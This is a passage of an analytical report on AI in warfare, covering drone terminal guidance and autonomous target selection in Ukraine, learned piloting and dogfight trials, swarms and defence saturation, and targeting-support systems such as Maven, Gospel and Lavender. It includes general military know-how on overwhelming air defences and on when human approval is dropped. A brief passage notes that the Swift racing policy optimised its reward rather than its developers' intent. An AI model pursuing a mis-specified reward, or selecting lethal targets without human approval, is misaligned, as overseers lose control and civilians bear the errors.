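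Soldiers' accounts from 2025 are much less favourable than the manufacturers' figures. ZIR's maker told CSIS that its module can engage targets moving at up to 64 km/h with a precision of about 90 cm, and CSIS gives a top target speed of 80 km/h for VGI-9. Both speeds are upper limits, given without a hit rate. Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "raw, unfinished tech" that coped badly with a vehicle on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said that AI targeting often fails in forests and can mistake a puddle for a vehicle. His crews found it most useful against targets that were already on fire.

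Both sides may be right, since a module that follows a lorry along an open road can lose it on a forest track. Other soldiers told Euromaidan Press that the software works best on flat, open ground. Manufacturers probably hold their demonstrations on that kind of terrain, but crews have to attack vehicles wherever they find them.

Poor products also damaged the technology's reputation. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, dates the first large-scale use of AI-guided drones to March 2024. By June, interest had collapsed. A company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, crews configured them badly, and the military concluded that the guidance didn't work. When upgrades are expensive, pilots often prefer to spend the money on another drone.

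Russia had similar problems. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, locks on to an armoured vehicle but swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The institute concluded in June 2025 that neither side was using drones with AI or machine learning at scale, and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature.

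By then both armies had turned to a simpler answer to jamming, the fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a thin cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries the video and the commands, so jammers have no effect. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre turned out to be far more effective than AI-based targeting. Lock-on software adds less when the alternative is a fibre-optic drone, because the pilot never loses the picture. Software has the advantage at distances the cable can't cover.

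Reports from 2026 were more favourable, especially for those longer distances. The journalist David Axe argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that AI terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem. He dates its large-scale use to 2025 for FPV drones and to 2026 for fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which reach the supply routes behind the front. His account is compatible with the institute's because they describe the war a year apart. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian volunteer organisation Dignitas, said in 2025 that AI targeting worked best against fixed, valuable targets 40 to 120 km away, where there is less risk of hitting friendly troops and strikes need less precision.

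It is hard to tell how much of the recent success comes from the software. Trench Art, Axe's newsletter, also reported in May 2026 that the collapse of Russian air defences had let Ukrainian drones attack more freely, and drones hit more often when fewer are shot down, whatever guidance system they use.

### Better accuracy without machine learning

Russian glide bombs show how a weapon can become more accurate for reasons other than machine learning. They are ordinary bombs fitted with wings and satellite navigation, which Ukraine tries to jam. To estimate how well the jamming works, journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua counted craters in satellite images, as Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports. They assumed that most of the bombs' targets were outside open fields. Near Selydove in June 2025, they found 704 craters, 285 of them outside fields, or 1.3 times the roughly 218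 expected if the bombs had fallen at random. On the Huliaipole front between May and July 2026, the ratio was between almost 2 and 3.5.

The journalists attribute the improvement to better antennas. These help the bomb receive satellite signals despite jamming, and they don't require machine learning. Russia moved from antennas with four elements to ones with eight and then twelve, and Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia now mass-produces one with sixteen.

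The crater method is rough. The journalists note that they don't know the coordinates the bombs were aimed at. Some of the apparent gain is also due to the terrain. At Selydove the ratio could not have exceeded 3.2 even if every bomb had landed outside the fields, so Huliaipole, where it was 3.5, must have a larger share of fields, which produces a higher ratio for the same accuracy. The journalists also found that accuracy fell slightly between May and July, which they think may mean that Ukrainian jamming was adapting.

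Drones' radios, antennas, cameras and tactics also improved while crews were receiving guidance software, so these improvements may explain part of any rise in hit rates.

### Drones that search an area

Some newer drones fly to an area and look for targets there, without a pilot marking one first. Recognition errors matter more in these drones, because the target the software selects may determine who is attacked.

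The best-known Ukrainian example is the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone from an American company that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded and financed. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) reports that it has a 2-metre wingspan, a polystyrene body and a 4.5 kg payload, and costs about $6,000. Accounts conflict on who approves its strikes.

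Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of the drones towards a rough target area and "use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, for the Turkish news agency Anadolu). UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, relays a different description from the German newspaper BILD, in which the software highlights and ranks objects and an operator approves selected targets over a Starlink satellite link before the drone attacks. According to Trench Art, the software can also complete a strike after the operator has lost contact.

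Both descriptions could fit one aircraft in different conditions. While the satellite link works, an operator can approve every target. If the link fails after approval, the software finishes an attack that a person ordered, as in ordinary terminal guidance. The accounts differ on what a Hornet does if it loses the link before anyone has approved a target. By Brown's account it could find a target and attack it, but by BILD's it would need an approval it could no longer receive. Both accounts come from people outside the programme, and they also disagree on the range. Brown puts it at over 100 miles (160 km), and BILD's unnamed source puts it at up to 100 km.

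Ukraine's official position is that people decide whether to strike, which the Defence Ministry repeated when it announced the Brave1 trial. The ministry also says that AI in middle-strike drones identifies targets in the final phase of flight, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). A person can still approve a strike when AI identifies the target, but a drone would need the same ability to strike without approval.

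Iryna Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) that a person should make the final decision, but her company uses two arrangements. With a "man in the loop", a person takes part directly in the critical decision. With a "man on the loop", the system carries out some stages itself while an operator watches and can intervene. This second arrangement needs a working link, so under heavy jamming the operator may be unable to watch or intervene. Another expert in the report expects operators to bring a drone to the right area, where it would search by itself if contact is lost. He warns that a drone flying 200 km alone could make an error and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

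In August 2026, Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claimed drones in one test had full authority to select and kill targets without human oversight. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The journal adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That can't be correct as worded, because the ministry has just tested AI in that stage and recommended six products. The rule presumably concerns the decision to strike.

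Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent in June 2026 that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations, but that mass deployment was a different challenge. The newspaper also reported that Ukraine would not let its long-range drones select their own targets any time soon. A Swedish drone has since carried out such a demonstration. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. Such a map keeps some human control by limiting where the software may choose a target, but it does not determine which target the software chooses within that area.

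### Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv

The evidence that weapons have selected their own targets in combat is stronger for Russia. In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone that reportedly selects targets without an operator's authorisation. It said Russian forces were launching the drone 30 to 50 times a day in test configurations.

In July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), Ukrainian investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station and that its software then picked the exact target, most likely some propane tanks. Debris from this and other strikes in the region contained small Nvidia computers, and the recovered drones had no communication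 antennas. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) adds that the object-recognition software in the wreckage was unencrypted and readable.

A drone without a radio link can't receive an approval in flight, so this is much better evidence than a manufacturer's claim or a video. However, it comes from one side in the war, and the missing antennas would also fit a drone flying to fixed coordinates, though the recognition software makes that less likely. The investigators inferred that the propane tanks were the target from what the software could recognise and where the drone struck.

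On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv by day with jet-powered drones. UNN's *Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian Air Force counted 29 heading for the city in five hours. The death toll had reached ten, with more than 50 injured, when UA.News published *Russia attacked Ukraine with strike drones* (2026). Some drones hit the city and others crashed there after Ukraine shot them down, so the toll doesn't show how many people died in strikes aimed by software.

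Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, blames the pattern of the strikes on a side effect of successful jamming. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Beskrestnov* (2026), he says that Kyiv's electronic defences block both satellite navigation and radio control, so the drones hit the city essentially "at random" on autonomous guidance. According to Skuratov's *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, Beskrestnov also explains that under jamming the standard program keeps the drone searching for a target for as long as it has fuel, while another setting makes it strike anywhere.

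Other officials called the attacks deliberate. One drone damaged a car park beside the National Opera and the German embassy opposite, and Kyrylo Budanov, head of the president's office, accused Russia of openly targeting diplomatic sites. Both explanations can be true. Russian planners may choose central Kyiv and let the software choose the building, much as the operators in Zaporizhzhia apparently chose the petrol station and let the drone choose the exact target. People also decide in advance what a drone does when it finds nothing it recognises, and if they program it to strike anyway, they accept that it may hit any building within reach.

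Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin believes Russia accepts these errors partly to learn from them. He argues that Russia's daytime strikes turn Kyiv into a test range, where Russia can calibrate its optical guidance and judge the results from footage residents post online (Kryzhanivska, *Ukraine Drone Brief*, 2026). Daylight would help a drone that steers by camera, but Lee also sees a political change, with Russia more willing to risk killing foreign diplomats. He expects Russia to build more of these drones and more cheap cruise missiles in 2027, and to fit both with AI.

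## Learned piloting and weapons that act in groups

Lock-on software mostly has to keep one object centered in an image. It is much harder to write rules for chasing another aircraft or cornering at the motors' limit, so developers have software learn these skills through practice.

### Learning by trial and reward

People can't label the right motor setting for every instant of a flight the way they label objects in a picture, so developers use reinforcement learning for piloting. The software tries actions, and a scoring rule rewards the ones that turn out well. The model that flies the drone, called a policy, takes the drone's estimated position, speed and tilt and outputs commands many times a second.

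Training usually starts in a simulator, where crashes damage no hardware and a computer can simulate thousands of drones at once. At first the policy's commands are more or less random and the drone crashes. After each batch of flights, the training program adjusts the policy's parameters so that commands followed by high rewards become more likely.

A policy learns to do whatever its reward measures, which may not be exactly what its developers want. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing system from the University of Zurich. Swift was rewarded for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view, but the reward took no account of the opponent. Human champions slow down when they have a safe lead. Swift always flew for the fastest expected time, so it could risk too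 much when ahead and too little when behind.

A policy that flies well in the simulator can also crash in the air, a problem engineers call the reality gap. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it mainly to small differences between real and simulated air and motors, and to the real drone's noisy estimate of its position, where a simulator has the exact value. The errors add up because a drone that drifts off course soon meets situations that were not in its training. The Zurich team measured these errors on real flights and added them to the simulator for further training. A team at Delft University of Technology instead varied the properties of its simulated drones at random, often by as much as half, so that the real drone would probably resemble some of them.

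Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* that the Delft simulator predicted race times well but did poorly at predicting crashes, because it did not model errors in the drone's camera-based position estimates. One policy survived about 90% of its simulated flights but crashed in two of seven real ones, when hard turns overloaded the accelerometers. Seven flights is a very small sample, but the pattern fits Cummings's warning about relying on simulation. A weapons buyer needs to know the failure rate at least as much as the speed.

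### Staged dogfights

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held simulated dogfights between F-16 fighters flown by software from eight companies. The winning program, from a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

The conditions favoured the software. It had perfect information about both aircraft, which Aviation Today (2020) notes never happens in real combat. Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* adds that the aircraft could use only their guns. It also reports that the pilot at first followed training rules that did not bind the software, such as staying 500 feet from the other aircraft. He lasted longer in each round as he gave up those habits, but he never scored a hit.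 Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, estimated that even a perfect system would need about ten years to reach a fighter like the F-15 or F-16.

AI agents began flying a real aircraft in December 2022, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot aboard. The opponents and weapons were still simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

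In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, about 1.1 seconds from a collision if that was their closing speed. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights, and that the Pentagon had not disclosed who won. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said a few months earlier that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but did not explain that structure. The only public score is from the simulator. The flights are good evidence that learned software can safely manoeuvre a real fighter close to another.

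Kendall attributed the advantage to reaction time, which he put at a few tenths of a second for the best pilot and a microsecond for the AI. A microsecond might be right for a single calculation, but sensors and position estimates add delay. Kaufmann and colleagues report that Swift takes 40 milliseconds from sensing to command, against an average of 220 for expert human pilots. At 100 km/h, that difference amounts to 5 metres of flight. This is a large advantage in a tight turn, but Swift is about five times faster than the pilots, not the "orders of magnitude" Kendall claimed.

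### Races against champions

Swift, an autonomous drone, raced three human champions in 2022 on an indoor track with seven gates. It won 5 of 9 races against one, 4 of 7 against another and 6 of 9 against the third. Fifteen wins out of 25 are consistent with a true win rate between 39% and 79%, so Swift had reached the champions' level but not clearly passed it. It did set the fastest time, by half a second. It hit a gate or the other drone in eight of its ten losses and was slower in the other two.

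Swift's developers had prepared on the track with a motion-capture system, which measures a drone's position from outside. The organisers of the April 2025 race in Abu Dhabi ruled that out and required every team to use the supplied drone with a single forward-looking camera. The Delft drone knocked out three former world champions in a row. According to *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026), this was the first time an AI-controlled drone had beaten a human pilot in an international racing competition.

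The Delft drone's wins were less one-sided than they sound. None of its three human opponents recorded a finishing time against it, but in the final the drone didn't record one either, and presumably won by getting further before it stopped. It was still fast, finishing its other two heats in 16.6 and 17.2 seconds, while two of the pilots it beat took between 19.7 and 24.1 seconds in heats they completed.

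The next year, in January 2026, a human pilot, MinChan Kim, beat the drone of TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, by five races to four. The AI team flew the fastest lap of the event, but in the deciding race its drone struck a gate and could not recover, according to the organisers' press release, ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). A TII researcher told the Khaleej Times that Kim won because he could recover from a crash, and that unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from another drone can disrupt the software.

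### What changes in combat

| Contest | Score | Help that combat would not provide |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA simulation, 2020 | AI 5–0 | Exact position and speed of both aircraft |
| Swift, 2022 | AI 15–10 | A map of the track and the same lighting as in training |
| X-62A, 2023 | Not published | A known opponent, agreed safety limits |
| Abu Dhabi, 2025 | AI won 3 heats of 3 | Gates of known size, shape and position |
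| Abu Dhabi, 2026 | Human 5–4 | A marked course, no jamming or enemy fire |

A drone race leaves out most of the kill chain. The drone doesn't have to detect targets among trees or tell civilian vehicles from military ones. The Delft system works out its position from the corners of rectangular gates, and Bahnam and colleagues say it would need further development to handle other shapes. Human opponents in a race try to fly faster and don't hide from the drone or try to shoot it down.

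The skill should transfer best to the last seconds of a chase, especially when one drone pursues another. It is also easy to copy. The network that flies the Delft drone has three layers of 64 units, or roughly ten thousand parameters, and runs on the drone's flight controller. The vision software still needs a small Nvidia computer. Bahnam and colleagues note that such fast flight has both offensive and defensive military uses, though they hope its main use will be civilian.

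The US Air Force is developing uncrewed combat jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside piloted fighters. By February 2026 it had installed autonomy software from Collins and Shield AI on the two prototypes, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). One prototype, the YFQ-42A, flew semi-autonomously for more than four hours, according to Army Recognition's *General Atomics YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Completes First Semi-Autonomous Mission* (2026).

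In July 2026 the other prototype, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired its first air-to-air missile. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the missile was inert and the target digital. According to Anduril, quoted by the defence news site TWZ, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage the target. The test shows that a person can order a shot from an uncrewed jet over a long-distance link, but not that the jet could win a dogfight. The jet may not need that ability, because tight turning matters less with a missile that steers itself towards a distant aircraft than it did in DARPA's guns-only contest.

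### What a swarm adds

A swarm is a group of weapons that share information and adjust to one another without a human controlling each one. Many attacks that people call swarms are mass launches, in which the drones fly at the same time but each follows its own instructions.

A simple example shows the difference. Twenty drones attack ten vehicles, the defence shoots down half the drones at random, and every surviving drone hits the vehicle it aims at.

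| How the drones divide the targets | Vehicles hit, on average |
|---|---|
| Each drone picks a vehicle at random | 6.4 |
| Planners assign two drones to each vehicle before launch | 7.5 |
| The surviving drones share out the vehicles in flight | 9.1 |

Drones that choose targets at random waste some strikes on the same vehicle. Under the fixed plan, a vehicle escapes if the defence shoots down both of its drones, which happens a quarter of the time. In the last row, the surviving drones reassign themselves, so a vehicle escapes only if fewer than ten drones are left. This is the only row that needs a swarm. A commander without one could get about the same result by launching 35 drones instead of 20 under the fixed plan, which would cost another $7,500 at $500 each. Swarming is therefore worth most when drones are expensive or hard to bring within range.

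Drones in a swarm can also share what they detect. If each drone has a 60% chance of spotting a vehicle and they miss for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one of three spots it is 94%. But sharing spreads mistakes too, because one drone that labels a farm vehicle as a rocket launcher could draw several others to it.

Sharing needs a radio link between the drones, which an enemy can jam. The drones are usually much closer to each other than to their pilots, so this link is harder to jam than the one to the pilots. The drones also have to avoid each other. At the 2025 race, the Delft drone flew into another team's drone because it had no way to detect it. When four AI drones started together in Abu Dhabi in 2026, two hit gates almost at once, a third spiralled off course, and one finished, the Khaleej Times reported. Drones in open country have more room than drones racing through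 small gates, but they may also have to avoid hills, wires and enemy fire.

### Swarms and mass launches in the war in Ukraine

In early 2025, Bondar studied Ukrainian work on swarms for CSIS and found only small experiments. That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used software from a company called Swarmer in combat more than 100 times. A typical group had three drones, one for reconnaissance and two with small bombs, and the largest had eight. A soldier approved the attack, and the drones then coordinated the timing of their strikes among themselves.

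The large attacks appear to be mass launches of drones that don't coordinate in flight. Accounts of the 29 jet-powered drones that flew at Kyiv in December 2026 give no sign that any changed course because another had crashed. Brown's description of hundreds of Hornets finding targets in one area would also fit drones that search separately. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy describes a Russian tactic in which a fixed-wing Molniya drone carries a smaller FPV drone to a release point, where the smaller drone leaves to attack. The two aircraft cooperate, but they follow a plan fixed before take-off.

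Video of an attack rarely shows whether the drones were coordinating, because thirty drones that arrive together could be sharing information or following the same timetable. Better evidence would come from radio signals between the drones, software in the wreckage, or drones that take over the targets of others that the defence has shot down. Procurement announcements don't help much either. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) described the Pentagon's Replicator programme as one for AI-based weapon "swarms", but the programme's announced goal was thousands or tens of thousands of vehicles within 18 to 24 months, and buying that many does not mean they can coordinate.

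### Saturating a defence

Mass alone can be enough to overwhelm a defence. Suppose that a site's guns and interceptors can engage at most 20 drones during one attack and stop 90% of those they engage. If N drones attack, the number that get through is on average:

leakage = N − 0.9 × (N or 20, whichever is smaller)

| Attacking drones | Get through | Share that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% |
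| 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 80 | 62 | 78% |

Up to 20 drones, the attacker has to add ten to get one more through. Beyond 20, every extra drone gets through, and better aim hardly helps the defender. Even a defence that stopped every drone it engaged would let 20 of 40 through instead of 22.

The limit comes mostly from time. A turret that detects drones at 1 km has 36 seconds before they arrive at 100 km/h. If it needs 4 seconds to aim at and destroy each one, it can stop nine. Detecting the drones at 2 km would double that number, and so would cutting the time per drone to 2 seconds. Machine learning can help the defender most by speeding up recognition and aiming.

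The attacker does better if all 40 drones arrive at once. If they came in four groups of ten, with enough time between groups for the defence to reload, only four would get through instead of 22. But planners can arrange a simultaneous arrival with a timetable, without machine learning or any link between the drones.

Machine learning helps drones saturate defences mainly by making jammers less effective. A jammer disrupts every radio-controlled drone within its range at once, so it isn't limited to a fixed number of targets. Against drones with terminal guidance or a fibre-optic cable, the defender has to rely on weapons that destroy them one by one, and can run out of time or ammunition.

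### Interceptors and automated turrets

The cheapest way to destroy a drone may be with another drone. Molloy describes Ukraine's interceptor drones as a new layer of its air defence. Their pilots face the same problem as FPV pilots attacking a vehicle, except that the target is small and moves quickly in three dimensions, so guidance software can help in the same way. Recognition may be easier because the target appears mostly against the sky instead of a forest. But many Ukrainian drones fly in the same airspace, and software that recognises drones without identifying whose they are would sometimes attack them.

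If each interceptor needs its own pilot, the number of trained pilots on duty limits how many attackers a defence can engage. An operator who could launch several interceptors and leave the final approach to software would raise that limit. Racing policies would need adapting for this. The Delft drone's top speed is about 100 km/h, while Russia's propeller-driven Shahed drones fly at roughly 185 km/h and the jet-powered ones are faster.

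Guns can also stop drones. The Pentagon is testing Edda, a portable turret that finds and shoots down small drones, including ones that emit no radio signals, according to Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms*. Its suppliers claim that it costs as little as $7 per target. They say it has completed many tests but have not disclosed the results, so its hit rate is unknown outside the programme.

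### Which side gains more

Molloy argues that cheap drones favour the attacker, because they deliver precise strikes at little risk to their operators and air defences built for a different kind of threat have proved insufficient. She reports that tactical drones cause about 80% of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70% of Russia's equipment losses. Those shares show that many drones get past the defences at the front, but they are weaker evidence about machine learning, because people steered most of those drones.

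On the other side, the makers of turrets and interceptors point to the price of each shot. If Edda really destroys a $500 drone for $7, the attacker loses about 70 times as much as the defender on every exchange. That comparison leaves out the price of the turrets, and the defender needs one everywhere the enemy might attack.

Suppose a turret costs $100,000 and can stop ten drones in one attack. An attacker can use up its capacity with ten $500 drones, and any more will get through. If the defender has 50 sites and cannot tell which one the enemy will choose, it needs 50 turrets, for $5 million. This gives the attacker a large cost advantage in a single surprise attack. But each attack uses up ten drones while the turrets can be reused, so after a thousand such attacks the attacker has also spent $5 million, on 10,000 drones. Ukraine alone uses that many about every day and a half, by Molloy's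 figure of more than 200,000 a month in 2025.

These prices are invented, and a front line has far more than 50 positions to protect, so the example cannot show which side gains more. But it may explain why people who study the same weapons disagree. Someone worried about one unexpected strike on an airfield or a power station has good reason to think the attacker gains more. In a long war, a turret that works and survives could favour the defender, but nobody has published test results showing whether such turrets work. Mobile defences also help the defender, which can buy fewer interceptors if each one can cover several sites.

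Kendall's argument about speed applies to both sides, but most strongly to a defender. "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," he said in 2023. The turret with 36 seconds to act could engage nine drones by itself. If a person took 4 seconds to approve each shot before the turret began to aim, it could engage only four. Approving fire at the whole group at once would save nearly all of that time, but the approval would also cover any friendly aircraft or bird that the software had wrongly included.

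## Software that proposes targets to commanders

Waiting for a person to approve each shot can use up most of the seconds a turret has to fire. In a planned air campaign, approval takes far less time than collecting information about a possible target, checking it and matching it with a weapon. A decision-support system, software that ranks or proposes targets or actions for people to approve, shortens that preparation, so the people who approve strikes receive many more proposals.

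### From raw data to a ranked list

The software first brings together drone video, satellite pictures, radar tracks, intercepted messages and written reports, which arrive in different formats. American staff used to collect them from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, said that collecting the data took 97% of the time and left 3% for analysis. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen quote him in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

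Models flag possible targets. Those that flag vehicles and buildings are mostly vision models, which draw boxes around objects in imagery. To flag people, software can score each person by how closely their phone records, contacts and addresses resemble those of known members of an armed group. The system links each result to what military databases hold about that place or person, and ranks the results by priority.

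The last step is to match targets with weapons. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of the Maven Smart System, a user selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen.

An error at any stage can pass into the final list. If an old database entry wrongly labels a building as a barracks, the reviewer sees a high-priority barracks. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to open the underlying records, which uses up some of the time the software saved.

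Cukor's figures give a rough idea of when greater speed starts to reduce checking. If software removed all the gathering and left the analysis unchanged, the same staff could handle about 33 times as many targets. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* claims that computer vision made the work ten times faster and text models made it another five times faster. If those gains multiply, the work is 50 times faster and staff now spend 2% of the old time on each target, less than the roughly 3% they once spent on analysis alone. Both sets of figures are estimates by people who worked on the programme, so the comparison is approximate.

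### Maven's staff savings and targets

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017. The data company Palantir builds the project's main product, the Maven Smart System, which had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. The Pentagon's AI chief says the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

The best-known figure on staffing comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. But the corps did this in exercises, without a wartime enemy hiding from it, and some of the 2,000 may have done work that an exercise doesn't need.

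Army leaders also hope a unit will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to strike one. If everyone in a 20-person cell did nothing but review targets, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before the system existed. The commander of the campaign put the total at 5,500 by about 11 March, according to notes in a later report from CSET, Probasco's institute. The number of targets struck also depends on how many missiles and aircraft are in range and how long planners have had to prepare, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the software.

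Maven's advantage seems to have come from searching far more imagery than human analysts could, rather than from better recognition. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites Defense Department data from 2024 in which the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The models have probably improved since then, but the army was already praising the system for how much imagery it could search.

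### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used at least two systems of this kind in Gaza. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and facilities to bomb, and Lavender lists people to target. Most public information about them comes from the Israeli magazine +972, whose sources are anonymous intelligence officers.

According to those sources, Gospel generates targets "almost automatically", and one former officer called it a "mass assassination factory", The Conversation reports. The army publicised its use of Gospel in November 2023, but described the output as recommendations for an analyst to check. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli armed forces until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. That is a 730-fold increase, but it compares a normal year with days of war, when far more people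 work on targets.

In April 2024, Abraham (2024) reported in *Lavender* what six Israeli intelligence officers had told him about the system of that name. The system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and people with high scores became potential targets. Abraham found a similar design in a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book's examples of useful characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

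| | Maven Smart System | Gospel | Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proposes | Objects in imagery, and weapons to strike them | Buildings and facilities | People |
| Main public evidence | Named officials, demonstrations, outside researchers | Anonymous officers, a former army chief, army statements | Anonymous officers |
| Reported scale | Over 1,000 targets struck in a day with its help | 100 targets a day | Up to 37,000 people listed |
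| Position of the armed forces | People make the final decision | Analysts check every recommendation | It is a database, not AI that identifies militants |

The Israeli army disputes the Lavender account more strongly than the other two. In a statement published by the Guardian, it said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and that the system is a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also calls the output advisory and says people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). But Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists.

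The disagreement is therefore about whether the software scored people and how much the officers checked. Six officers described the same system, with a cut-off that a database for comparing sources would not need. This is fairly strong evidence that it scored people. The precise numbers are less certain, and Fortune (2024) could not verify the unnamed sources' accounts.

### Twenty seconds for each name

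Lavender reportedly listed as many as 37,000 people, and Israeli intelligence reportedly knew that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. If those figures are right, Lavender wrongly listed up to about 3,700 people.

According to Abraham, the 10% came from a manual check of several hundred names picked at random from the system's list. It therefore measures precision. As with the rare military vehicles earlier in the report, a list can have this error rate even if the software wrongly lists fewer than two in every thousand civilians. If the sample contained 300 names, the full list could contain anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000 errors through chance alone. The error rate would rise if officers lowered the cut-off to make the list longer. Abraham's sources said that the cut-off did move, and that a broader definition of a militant brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

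These 3,700 people would not all have been attacked. The number also does not include relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on people the system had listed correctly. A third system, which the officers called Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the army when a listed person came home, often to their family.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was male, according to the extract published by Longreads (2024). At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

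| Time for each name | Total review time | Days for 20 officers working 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 1.3 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 19 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 116 |

Spending half an hour on each name would have taken 20 officers almost four months, so an army that wanted to use the whole list within weeks had to find more reviewers or shorten the review. The 20-second figure comes from one person describing his own practice, and others may have taken longer. But even a careful check of the target's sex can't distinguish a militant from a male civil defence worker, and Fortune reports that the data behind Lavender included some civil defence workers.

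Rejection rates would be a better test of review than the time it takes. If 10% of the names on a list are wrong and reviewers reject 1% of the list, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. An army could also add known mistakes to a practice list and count how many its reviewers find.

### Why people accept the list

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice, even when other information contradicts it. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice.

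In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people use a computer aid in a simplified flight simulator. All participants had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the people who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, people followed it about 65% of the time.

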